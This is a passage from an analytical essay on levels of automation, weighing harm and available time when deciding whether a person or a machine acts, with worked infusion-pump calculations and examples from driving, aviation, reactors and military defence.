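But SAE International also expects others to use the levels to prescribe requirements. The purposes listed in the 2021 edition include settling the scope of laws and regulations and providing a framework for specifications and technical requirements. Regulators have used the levels in this way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted them as its standard categories for automated vehicles. S&P Global explains that under the United Nations framework, one regulation covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems and another covers advanced Level 2 systems, for which the driver remains responsible. China has written a separate mandatory standard for Level 2, which takes effect in January 2027. City News Service reports that under the new Chinese rules, carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels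 3 and 4.

A regulator can reasonably use a descriptive level to decide which rules apply, but the rules need further information, such as how fast the system can drive. According to S&P Global, Level 3 systems in Germany until recently worked only up to 60 km/h on approved motorways. Mercedes-Benz later raised its system's limit to 95 km/h. At the higher speed, a car has about two and a half times as much kinetic energy and travels about 26 metres per second instead of 17. The system is still at Level 3, although a crash could do more harm and the driver would have less time to avoid an obstacle at a given distance.

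The September 2026 edition partly addresses one of Canellas and Haga's complaints, that names such as "Partial Driving Automation" refer only to what the machine can do. The new short description of Level 2 mentions driver support for steering and speed, continual supervision by the driver, and intervention when needed. This makes the driver's job clearer, although SAE International warns that the short descriptions are not the definitions. The short descriptions contain no measure of harm, and "when needed" is no more precise about time than "immediately" was.

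Sheridan has defended his own scale in a similar way. Canellas and Haga quote him as saying in 2018 that he never intended levels of automation as "a prescription for designing automation". He also considered the driving categories a key example of levels that do not suit their context. His defence works for the 1978 scale but not for the 2000 model he helped to write. That model was explicitly a method for deciding how much to automate, so its lack of thresholds is a defect.

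### Other critics and the scales they mean

Many authors criticise levels of automation, but fewer object that the levels omit harm and time. Shneiderman criticises the ten-level scale and other one-dimensional scales, including SAE's, because they represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. Jamieson and Skraaning criticise models based on human information processing, including the 2000 model, for predicting behaviour poorly. Neither criticism addresses the harm an error could cause.

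Other authors record harm separately from the level, which indirectly acknowledges the omission. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) recommends the SAE levels as a good description of automation but covers potential harm under a separate heading. Its example is that a small vacuum cleaner with poor coordination can do little damage, while a larger robot assistant with the same fault could hurt someone. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) also compares systems on potential harm and autonomy separately. It identifies the opposite gap in regulation, since most of the existing rules it considers neither mention autonomy nor allow for the possibility that no human is in control.

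Adding a factor called "time" doesn't necessarily cover urgency. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, combines five levels with twelve characteristics of a function, including safety risk and "time consumption". Time consumption means whether the function seems quick or slow to the user, not how long the user has to prevent an accident.

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO make the closest recent version of the charge. They find that level frameworks in general offer little help with decisions that depend on context in settings such as healthcare, emergency response and military operations, where failures can have immediate and severe effects. They argue that a machine's authority should vary with the sensitivity of the action. Their own proposal extends an eight-level scale from NASA.

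The researchers tested the idea with a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts tried one interface at level 4 of the NASA scale and another at level 6, in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so they built a mixed design and had two more experts evaluate it. Four experts are too few to establish which design is safer, but their preferences fit the view that no single level suits every action and every degree of urgency.

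In the mixed design, the boats can carry out routine manoeuvres by themselves, but safety-critical actions and those that could escalate a conflict need "human-approved execution". Van Tuijn and colleagues define this as execution after either explicit approval or the end of a visible countdown, so the boat goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond. That is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although the name suggests level 5. A reviewer of such a design would need to ask what happens when the countdown ends, how much harm the action could do by then, and whether an operator under threat has enough time to stop it.

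## Weighing the harm of a wrong action or a missed one

Harm can come from acting wrongly or from failing to act in time. A higher level of automation usually makes a system less likely to miss a needed action but more likely to take an unneeded one.

Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, examined 37 accidents in aviation, other transport, process control and elsewhere. They concluded that switching off the automation in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster because the manual recovery was wrong or too slow, and so has leaving it on, because the automation could not cope. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost an engine and began to roll. The autopilot counteracted the roll until it could do no more, and the aircraft dropped steeply before the pilot took over and recovered. In 1994, the autopilot of an ATR-72 near Chicago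 was counteracting the effect of ice on the wings. It disengaged at its limit, as designed, and the surprised crew could not regain control.

The two errors for the invented infusion pump are a missed stop and a needless stop. The table lists the harm of each outcome in arbitrary units, with one missed stop as harmful as twenty needless ones.

| What is happening | The drug stops | The drug keeps flowing |
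|---|---|---|
| The patient's breathing is failing | Correct: 0 | Missed stop: 100 |
| The alarm is false | Needless stop: 5 | Correct: 0 |

### The expected-value comparison

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a way to decide whether a person or a machine should handle such events. They compare the expected value of each, which is the average result over many occasions when every outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The comparison needs the probability that a failure is present, the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for the person and for the machine, and the benefits and costs of correct and incorrect decisions. In the standard form of such a calculation:

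expected value = p × [(1 − m) × B1 − m × C1] + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × B2 − f × C2]

Here p is the probability that a failure is present, m is the probability of missing it, and f is the probability of acting when nothing is wrong. B1 is the benefit of catching a failure and C1 is the cost of missing one. B2 is the benefit of correctly leaving things alone and C2 is the cost of a needless action. The designer calculates the value once with the person's m and f and once with the machine's, then chooses the person or the machine, whichever gives the higher value.

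Subtracting one result from the other gives a shorter test. The machine is better if:

p × (person's m − machine's m) × (B1 + C1) > (1 − p) × (machine's f − person's f) × (B2 + C2)

The left side is the harm avoided because the machine misses fewer failures, and the right side is the harm added because it takes more needless actions. If the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, it is the better choice however harmful each error is, and the designer can skip the difficult work of estimating those harms. They affect the choice only when the person makes fewer errors of one kind and the machine makes fewer of the other. Even then, only the ratio between the two harms matters, so a hospital has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed stop, but does not have to put a price on a death.

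The method assumes that the harm of an error and the probability of failure do not depend on who decides. It also assumes that every case is either a failure or not, that the error rates are known, and that the long-run average is the right thing to compare.

### The invented pump with ample time

Suppose that the nurse always has enough time to reach the patient and judge the alarm. Of the pump's alarms, 20% are real. The nurse recognises 95% of the real events and wrongly stops the drug in 10% of the false ones. The alternative is a pump that stops the drug at every alarm. Since the correct outcomes cost nothing, the comparison is between two average losses per alarm, and the lower one is better:

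machine: 0.8 × 5 = 4.0

nurse: 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.10 × 5 = 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4

The machine always stops the drug when a real event sets off the alarm, but in four cases out of five it stops the drug needlessly. The nurse occasionally fails to stop the drug during a real event, which is far worse than a needless stop, but she still does better on average because she avoids most of the needless stops.

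If c is the loss from a needless stop, the machine's average loss is 0.8c and the nurse's is 1.0 + 0.08c. The machine's loss is therefore lower when 0.72c is less than 1.0, or when c is less than about 1.4. (The nurse's average loss in the original example is also 1.4, but this is a coincidence.) The same method gives a break-even value for each of the other inputs, changing one at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | The machine wins if the value is |
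|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless stop | 5 | Below about 1.4 |
| Cost of a missed stop | 100 | Above 360 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 20% | Above about 47% |
| Real events the nurse misses | 5% | Above 18% |
| False alarms at which the nurse stops the drug | 10% | Above 75% |

The designer turns the result into a ceiling by matching each candidate level to the behaviour it produces. At level 7, the pump stops the drug at every alarm and then informs the nurse, so the loss is 4.0. At level 5, the drug stops only if the nurse approves, so the loss is 1.4. With ample time, level 6 also loses 1.4, because the nurse can judge every alarm and cancel the countdown for any she thinks is false. The ceiling is therefore below level 7. Harm alone does not separate level 5 from level 6, which differ only when nobody responds before the countdown ends.

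The calculation includes only events that trigger the alarm. If the sensor fails to register a patient's shallow breathing, the pump does nothing at any level from 4 to 7, so the hospital has to reduce that danger with a better sensor or regular checks.

The choice of criterion also affects which option is better. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss alternatives to expected value, and a well-known one in decision theory is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. After an alarm, the worst outcome with the always-stopping pump is a needless stop, a loss of 5, while the worst with the nurse is a missed stop, a loss of 100. By this rule the pump is the better choice, although its average loss is nearly three times the nurse's. A hospital that prefers this rule accepts 80 interruptions of pain relief in every 100 alarms to prevent one missed stop.

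### When the two errors are hard to separate

Events often fall between failure and no failure. A patient's slow breathing may concern one doctor and not another, and the same rate may be harmless in sleep but alarming after surgery. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) therefore lets an event be dangerous to some degree between 0 and 1, and a response be partial in the same way. Each case can then count partly as a correct detection and partly as an error. If breathing counts as 0.6 dangerous and the pump stops the drug completely, the case is 0.6 of a correct detection and 0.4 of a false alarm. Halving the flow would be a weaker response, which the yes-or-no version of the calculation cannot represent. This refinement is useful for borderline patients, but someone still has to decide how dangerous a given patient's breathing is on that scale.

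The comparison also treats the nurse and the machine as alternatives, although at level 5 they work together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then checks the data and confirms or rejects the alert. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to get the best detection and false alarm rates from the machine alone. They found that this setting does not give the best joint performance, which depends heavily on how the person responds to the alerts.

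People begin to ignore an alarm after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* points out that rare hazards make the problem worse. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 involves a real event, about 10 of every 11 alarms will still be false. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

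In the pump example, four out of five alarms are false, so the nurse's 5% miss rate may rise. If the cry-wolf effect raises it above 18%, the always-stopping pump becomes the better choice. But it would be premature to raise the level of automation for that reason before trying to improve the sensor, since fewer false alarms would help whether the nurse or the pump makes the decision.

### Reversibility and who bears the harm

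The harm of a wrong action depends on whether anyone can undo it. A needless stop is rated 5 and a death 100 largely because a nurse can restart an infusion but nobody can reverse a death. How much can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices. If the pain from a needless stop builds up steadily, restarting the drug in a little over a quarter of the time the designer assumed would lower the harm from 5 to about 1.4, the machine's break-even point.

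The choice between levels 7, 8 and 9 therefore affects how much harm a wrong action does, because a nurse who is told at once about a needless stop can correct it sooner than one who has to ask. A designer can also make the action easier to reverse, for example by having the pump pause the drug briefly and sound a second alarm.

Stopping an operation can increase risk. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different space companies about how much autonomy to give their robots. One said that the company let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, even though a badly timed abort could put the whole operation at higher risk. Others worried that an operator under pressure would waste propellant, but they also valued human checks because failures in space can be so costly. Five interviews cannot establish how common such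 decisions are, but the abort example shows why a reviewer should consider both errors a person with a veto can make, which are cancelling something necessary and failing to cancel something harmful.

The people who rate the harm of each error are often not the people who suffer it. With the invented pump, both errors harm the patient, but the hospital may face a lawsuit over a death and hear very little about an hour of pain. If its managers rated the harm of a needless stop at 1 instead of 5, the calculation would favour the machine. Sheridan and Nadler note that decision-makers differ in their willingness to take risks and in how much weight they give their own losses compared with those of others. A specification should therefore record who chose the ratings, and patients and nurses should have a say in them.

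The calculation also adds up harms without accounting for who suffers them. If one group of patients has a condition that often causes false sensor readings, these patients may experience most of the needless stops while everyone else benefits from the fast response. The average loss would not show this disparity, so the hospital would have to calculate the loss for each group.

### Estimating rare disasters

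A hospital can estimate that 20% of alarms are real by counting them for a few months. Estimating the probability of something that has never happened on the ward is far harder. Sheridan and Nadler report that people estimate proportions fairly well unless the probability is close to 0 or 1. They tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as the same, although the first is a thousand times as likely. If an accident would cause a loss of a million units, the expected loss per operation is 10 units in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Overlooking that difference can change whether acting or not acting has the lower expected loss.

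Estimates of harm are unreliable too. According to Sheridan and Nadler, people find a 50% chance of survival more acceptable than a 50% chance of death, and they judge an event to be more likely if it is easy to remember. A team that sets its figures just after a widely reported overdose may therefore choose different ones from a team that sets them a year later. A team can easily check whether wording affects its answers by asking the same question in terms of lives saved and lives lost.

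Testing alone is seldom enough to show that serious errors are acceptably rare. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if no failures occur in n independent trials, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that a fatal error happens in fewer than one in 100,000 operations would therefore take about 300,000 trials without one.

A more practical approach is to start with the break-even value and ask whether the true figure could be on the other side of it. In the example, the hospital does not need to know whether the nurse misses 4% or 6% of real events, because the decision would change only at 18%. If the plausible range includes the break-even value, the calculation has not settled the question, however many decimal places it is carried to.

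If a wrong action would be catastrophic and irreversible while waiting would do little damage, it is sensible to let the potential harm limit the level of automation. The designer should keep the decision with a person even if the estimated probability of error is tiny. This rule does not help when a missed action would be equally catastrophic. The designer then has to reduce the risk of one of the errors, for example by adding an independent sensor.

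### Leaving the final act to a person

Designers who automate a decision that could do great harm can still keep the last step manual. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recommend this in their four-stage model of automation and call it error trapping, because the person who carries out the action gets a final chance to notice that the machine has chosen wrongly. The system's profile then combines a high level of automation for deciding with a lower one for acting.

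They support the rule with studies of data entry in flight management systems, the cockpit computers that store a route and guide the aircraft along it. A typical system displays a change of route and waits for the pilot to confirm it before the aircraft turns, so the crew can compare the entry with where they mean to go. This evidence is relevant but narrow, because a trained crew usually knows the intended route already. A nurse who has just walked into the room may have nothing to compare the pump's recommendation with until she has examined the patient.

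The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows two limits of the rule. Sheridan and Nadler associate the accident with confusion over the codes for waypoints in the flight management system, so a human step at data entry did not catch that error. Inagaki points out that when the ground proximity alarm sounded, the pilots immediately began to climb but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent. He thinks a mechanism that retracted it automatically could have prevented the crash, and he finds it hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together. The expected-value comparison strongly favors automating the retraction, because a needless one would have done almost no harm and the missed one was fatal.

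The harms of a wrong action and a missed one are more evenly balanced in aircraft collision avoidance. Inagaki notes that TCAS occasionally gives unnecessary instructions, so pilots' freedom to disregard them can prevent a wrong action. But it also lets them reject correct ones. Sheridan and Nadler attribute the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, to a pilot's decision to follow air traffic control's advice instead of TCAS's instruction.

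Error trapping also protects against wrong actions but not missed ones. A person can refuse a bad proposal, but has nothing to check if the machine misses a problem. Sheridan and Nadler describe a 2001 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid was highly reliable and helped controllers report conflicts sooner. In one scenario, however, it did not flag a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's intention to change course, and the controllers noticed the conflict late or not at all. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than when they handled the same conflict without the aid.

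The manual step also adds work. In 100 alarms from the invented pump, the nurse prevents 72 of the 80 needless stops, which avoids 360 units of harm, and misses one of the 20 real events, which adds 100. The net benefit is 260 units, or 2.6 per alarm, so the manual step is worthwhile only if the extra burden is less than that. The burden is smaller than 100 visits, because a nurse would also have to visit after an automatic stop to check the patient and perhaps restart the drug. But she could finish another task before that visit, whereas she has to come immediately when the pump is waiting for approval.

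Extra steps can also obstruct a necessary action. Sheridan and Nadler recommend two or more activation steps for controls such as aircraft exit doors, to prevent accidental use, but warn that this limits access in a crisis. For the pump, a single large button would be better than a menu and a password. A manual step also doesn't make up for a design that is hard to use. Their review includes a real morphine overdose from an infusion pump, which they link to disregarded complaints from nurses about its programming.

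### Whether people rely on automation differently when more is at stake

The nurse's error rates could change if she knows that a mistake may be fatal. She might check each alarm more carefully, or she might defer to the machine to avoid responsibility for overruling it. Experiments have had mixed results.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust*, asked participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Participants trusted the human adviser more as the perceived risk increased, and trusted the automation less as their workload increased. The experiment built on one by Lyons and Stokes (2012), which found that people followed the human adviser less often when the decision was riskier. Both results may be right, because the 2016 result concerns the trust people reported and the 2012 result concerns what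 they did. What people do matters more for setting a level of automation, since a nurse who reports distrusting the pump may still press the button every time.

*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* tested the effects of both the stakes of a task and etiquette, meaning how politely or intrusively automation interacts with its user. Different groups experienced good or bad etiquette in domains of high or low criticality. Every participant used automation that was 60% or 80% reliable and that helped either to analyse information or to make decisions. Bad etiquette made people rely on the automation more. This improved performance when the automation was most capable, helping with decisions at 80% reliability, but it also increased workload and reduced people's confidence in themselves. Etiquette affected performance and confidence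 more in the low-criticality domain, which suggests that people who believed the task was important were less influenced by it.

These results do not justify a fixed correction to the nurse's error rates. The researchers created high stakes through scenarios and instructions, and no participant's mistake could have killed anyone. The hospital should measure how often its own nurses miss real events and how often they stop the drug needlessly, using realistic simulations with the pump's actual alarm and a normal workload. The simulations should include cases where the pump's recommendation is wrong, because a nurse who approves every recommended stop would have a perfect record on real events without improving on the pump's recommendations.

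## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

In the invented infusion pump example, harm averages 1.4 units per alarm when a nurse with ample time makes the decision, compared with 4.0 when the pump stops the drug every time. But the nurse can prevent harm only if she reaches the bed in time, and on a busy ward she sometimes won't. The designer therefore needs a time budget, which adds up how long each part of a person's response takes and compares the total with the time available.

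### Drawing up a time budget

The table splits the time needed into its four parts, for the nurse and for a driver who has to take over from an automated car.

| Part | Nurse with the invented pump | Driver taking over | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the alarm | Hears or sees the request | Noise, or a warning that is only visual |
| Understanding | Walks to the bed and checks the patient and the sensor | Looks at the road and mirrors | Distance, heavy traffic |
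| Deciding | Chooses whether to stop the drug | Chooses whether to brake or steer | Ambiguous signs, several reasonable options |
| Acting | Presses the button | Returns hands and feet to the controls, then brakes or steers | A password on the pump, a phone in the driver's hand |

Splitting the response into steps shows where a designer can save time. If the nurse spends most of the response time walking, a louder alarm will help very little, but a second nurse nearby could help a lot.

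If the pump waits for 20 seconds of slow breathing before it sounds the alarm, those 20 seconds count toward the time a person needs to notice the problem. The time available already excludes the time the action takes to work, so the designer should not subtract it again.

A person can often respond too late even if their average response time is shorter than the time available. If the time available is 120 seconds and the nurse takes 40, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80, 95, 130, 180 and 240 seconds in ten unannounced drills, she is late in three of them, even though her mean is 100 seconds. Response times often follow this pattern, with many fairly quick responses and a few very slow ones, because a person can be much slower than usual but only slightly faster.

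The time available also varies, since some patients deteriorate faster than others. The designer needs to know how often, in a single event, the nurse needs more time than the patient has. If the sickest patients are in the rooms farthest from the nurses' station, comparing the time a typical nurse needs with the time a typical patient has will understate the danger.

### The invented pump when the nurse is sometimes late

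Suppose the nurse arrives in time for 70% of alarms, as she did in the drills. The other figures stay the same, including the 20% of alarms that are real and the 95% of real events she recognises. If she arrives too late for a real event, the harm is the same as for a missed stop. Lateness does not change her loss from false alarms, which is still 0.4.

nurse: 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.95) × 100 + 0.4 = 7.1

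The machine's loss is still 4.0, so it is now the better choice, although the nurse judges alarms as well as before. Their losses would be equal if she arrived in time for about 86% of alarms. Ten drills are too few to show whether the ward's true rate is above or below that figure, because seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

A veto window combines the two. In 70% of alarms the nurse decides before the countdown ends, so the average loss is the same as with ample time. In the other 30% the loss is the same as for the machine alone:

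veto window: 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 2.18

| Design | Loss with ample time | Loss if the nurse is in time for 70% of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5: the drug stops only if the nurse approves | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Level 6: the drug stops unless the nurse cancels in time | 1.4 | 2.18 |
| Level 7: the drug stops at every alarm | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Harm alone could not separate level 5 from level 6, but lateness does. The veto window has the lowest loss at any arrival rate between 0% and 100%, provided that several assumptions hold:

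- **The countdown ends just before the last useful moment.** If a shorter countdown let the nurse reach only 40% of alarms in time, the loss would be 2.96. If the countdown ran past the last useful moment, the automatic stop would come too late and the loss would be at least 7.1, no better than leaving the decision to the nurse.
- **The nurse judges as well in a hurry as with ample time.** If she cancelled more than 18% of the necessary stops when she arrived, a pump that always stops the drug would be better.
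- **She is equally likely to be late for real and false alarms.** If she reached only 60% of the real ones in time, and enough false ones to keep the overall rate at 70%, leaving the decision to her would cost 9.0. The veto window would cost about 2.0, because the machine covers the real events she misses through lateness.
- **She comes as quickly as before.** A nurse who knows that the pump will stop by itself may finish another task first, which moves the loss towards 4.0.

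The first assumption is hard to satisfy with a fixed countdown because patients deteriorate at different rates. A cautious designer would set the countdown for those who deteriorate fastest and accept more needless stops for the rest. Another option is to slow the infusion as soon as the alarm sounds, which gives the nurse more time before anyone has to decide whether to stop it completely.

### Reactors and aircraft

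Nuclear reactors use a high level of automation for shutdown because people would often be too slow. Some faults develop in seconds, while a crew facing dozens of alarms may need minutes to work out what has happened. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, and in many reactors electromagnets hold them above the core. When a measurement such as pressure or neutron flux crosses a set limit, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets and the rods drop under their own weight within a few seconds. Operators can also start the shutdown themselves, but the automatic shutdown does not require their approval.

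The difference in harm supports the same design. A needless shutdown interrupts production, whereas a missed one could damage the core. The shutdown also gives the crew time for other decisions. The fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling, but the crew has longer than the first few seconds to make some of the choices about how to cool it. A designer can therefore automate the shutdown completely and leave people more authority over the slower functions.

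The collision avoidance system TCAS leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots, who according to Inagaki have five seconds to begin it. This is workable because TCAS has already completed the steps that take most of the time. It has detected the other aircraft, predicted the collision and chosen whether to climb or descend, so a trained pilot sitting at the controls mainly has to act. Five seconds would not be enough for a ward nurse who first had to walk to the patient's bed.

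Even so, acting can be difficult, because the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and adjust the aircraft's pitch until it climbs or descends at the advised rate, a technique pilots rarely use. Airbus has developed a version in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. The emergency is the same whether the pilot or the autopilot flies, so a short deadline does not by itself determine the level of automation.

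Some aircraft have a veto window for a loss of cabin pressure. The system warns the crew and starts a countdown. If the pilots neither cancel it nor take control, the aircraft turns off its route and descends rapidly. Pilots without enough oxygen can lose consciousness, and then no countdown would be long enough for them to respond. The window gives a conscious crew time to cancel an unnecessary descent, while the aircraft still descends if the pilots have passed out.

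### How long drivers take at Level 3

Level 3 of SAE's J3016, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request, is much harder to assess. The driver may be watching a film when the request comes, and often has to work out what is wrong and what to do. Unlike a reactor, a car on a motorway may have no safe state it can reach within seconds.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the time between a takeover request or critical event and the driver's intervention. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, almost all from simulators. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which participants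 had little reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| A handheld device instead of none | 1.33 seconds longer |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds longer |
| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
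| A sound instead of a visual-only request (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

These results are hard to apply because drivers who have more time tend to take longer, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A measured takeover time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, and a driver who responds slowly in a relaxed test may still be fast enough in an emergency. Several of the studies also found that drivers braked or steered quickly but hazardously when time was short, so a fast response does not prove that the driver understood the situation.

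A mean of 2.72 seconds therefore does not justify giving drivers three seconds. Some individuals were much slower than their group's average, and groups with longer averages also tended to vary more. The averages exclude participants who did not respond at all, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on such extremes and that their data cannot establish how much time is safe. Designers can still use the comparisons to find ways to shorten the response, such as adding a sound to the request or prohibiting handheld devices.

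Takeover time also ends too early for a full time budget, because the driver may only just have touched the brake. Driving researchers use "time budget" for the time that the car allows, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, divide it into two parts:

time allowed = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for braking or steering after the driver has resumed control. A review of 100 articles found recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds for the takeover time and buffer combined. In the experiments used to estimate the buffer, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of the time allowed came after the driver's first response. However, in most of the experiments listed in the review, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest time tested, so it is unclear whether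 drivers would have done better with more.

Giving drivers too much time can also cause problems. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and that beyond a certain point extra time improves safety little. They conclude that no fixed amount of time suits every driver, and that a car should predict how long its driver will take and add a buffer. This would help with known differences, such as whether the driver is holding a phone, but the prediction can still be wrong for the rare, slow drivers who make it unsafe to rely on an average.

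The same three researchers tested buffers in a simulator for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). Each of 57 drivers had to take back control nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash seven seconds ahead. Safety and comfort were best when about five or six seconds remained after the driver resumed control. Since the total was fixed, only drivers who reacted within about two seconds had that much time left. Their better results may be partly because they were quick or attentive, so the experiment doesn't show that five or six seconds would be enough for a slower driver.

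With the same seven seconds, drivers in denser traffic came closer to a collision, braked harder and felt that they had less time. Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz allows ten seconds on real roads. At 95 km/h, the current limit of its system, a car travels about 264 metres in that time. The car therefore has to recognise a stationary obstacle from at least that distance to give the driver the full ten seconds.

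Evidence from real roads confirms that danger can grow after a takeover. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. For these cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to collide if their speeds stayed the same. In 78.5% of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

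These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many intervened without any request from the car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started doing so before the system disengaged. The figures are therefore not Level 3 takeover times, but they show why a time budget should continue until the danger stops growing. Even when a driver is supervising, the danger often peaks after they first touch the brake.

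### The critique of the Level 3 definition

In 2019, Inagaki and Sheridan argued that the definition of Level 3 in the 2016 edition of J3016 was incomplete because it did not provide for a driver who fails to respond. Under that definition, the system issues a request for the driver to take over, waits for an appropriate time and disengages, which leaves nobody controlling the car if the driver is asleep or confused.

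They compared designs by expected value. Let p be the probability that the driver takes over, a the benefit if this succeeds, b the benefit if the car brings itself to a safer state, such as a stop on the shoulder, and c the cost if nobody is in control. For a car that disengages after the deadline and one that keeps control until the driver responds, the values are:

disengages after the deadline: p × a − (1 − p) × c

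keeps control until the driver responds: p × a + (1 − p) × b

The second design is better by (1 − p) × (b + c), which is positive whenever there is any chance that the driver will not respond. Inagaki and Sheridan place this design at level 5 on the ten-level scale, because control transfers only after the driver accepts the transfer.

In a level 6 design, a driver who feels unable to cope can refuse the request by pressing a button, and the car then brings itself to a safer state. This is better than the 2016 definition, under which an unwilling driver can only leave the request unanswered, but worse than the level 5 design, because the car still disengages if the driver does nothing. The worst design disengages almost immediately after announcing that it will.

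Inagaki and Sheridan proposed two ways to fix the definition. SAE International could restore a category from its 2014 edition and place it between Levels 3 and 4. In that category, the car asks the driver to take over but can reach a safer state if the driver doesn't. Alternatively, SAE could revise Level 3 to allow the automation to act as the fallback when nobody responds.

The calculation assumes that drivers respond equally often in both designs, but drivers who learn that the car will handle an emergency itself may become less willing to take over. This would matter if people handled the emergency better than the car, but it would not reverse the result as long as an uncontrolled car was by far the worst outcome.

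The car may not always be able to reach a safe state without the driver. If it requests a takeover because a sensor has failed, for example, it may not be able to find the shoulder. A car that can always reach a safe state without help can reasonably be classed as Level 4. Inagaki and Sheridan reject that classification because the driver in their design is still expected to be ready to respond, and a Level 4 user does not have to be. The disagreement is over whether the level should reflect what the car can do or what the driver has to do, but safety depends more on what the car can do than on its level.

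They suggested two ways to make the takeover easier. The car could start braking when it issues the request, which alerts the driver and lengthens the time available. But braking might also encourage more drivers to take over, which would be a disadvantage if the car handles emergencies better than they do. The car could also share control for a while through forces on the steering wheel, so that the driver does not have to resume the whole task at once.

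### Whether time pressure changes reliance on automation

A person who arrives in time may still lack the time to check the machine's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then with suggestions from an AI system at least two weeks later. In each round, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

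The suggestions improved the experts' overall performance. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted incorrect advice. The time limit did not make this more frequent, though it did make the experts rely more heavily on the advice, and their errors were larger when the advice was wrong.

Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied less on it. Both results are plausible, because accepting advice saves time if checking it is slow, but reading and interpreting the advice also takes time, and a person who already has an answer may ignore it. Experience may also matter, since the more experienced pathologists relied less on the system.

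The effect of the invented pump's veto window depends on which way a hurried nurse errs. If she accepts every automatic stop, she prevents no needless ones, and the loss rises from 2.18 to 4.0, the same as with no veto. If she distrusts the pump and cancels too readily, she may cancel necessary stops, and the loss can be even higher. We can't predict from an experiment on estimating percentages which error a nurse will make at a bedside, so the hospital should measure her decisions with the actual countdown running.

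### Defence against time-critical attacks

In military policy, a shortage of time can justify giving a machine authority even when the possible harm is very high. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets rules for autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes an exemption from this review for systems that defend installations and their personnel against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise these systems, and they may select and engage only materiel targets (equipment, not people).

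A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that the defenders cannot deal with them individually. If an operator needs ten seconds to assess one missile, assessing twenty that arrive together takes 200 seconds. The time needed can therefore exceed the time available even when the operator could easily handle any one missile.

The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out, so the exemption only removes a review. The restrictions on targets and supervision limit the harm, but a system could still mistake a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile. The operator may be unable to prevent such an error, because an attack that is too fast for them to approve each shot may also be too fast for them to veto each one. Their most useful decision may be whether to switch the system on, because they can make it before the attack, while there is still time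 to consider who else is in the area.

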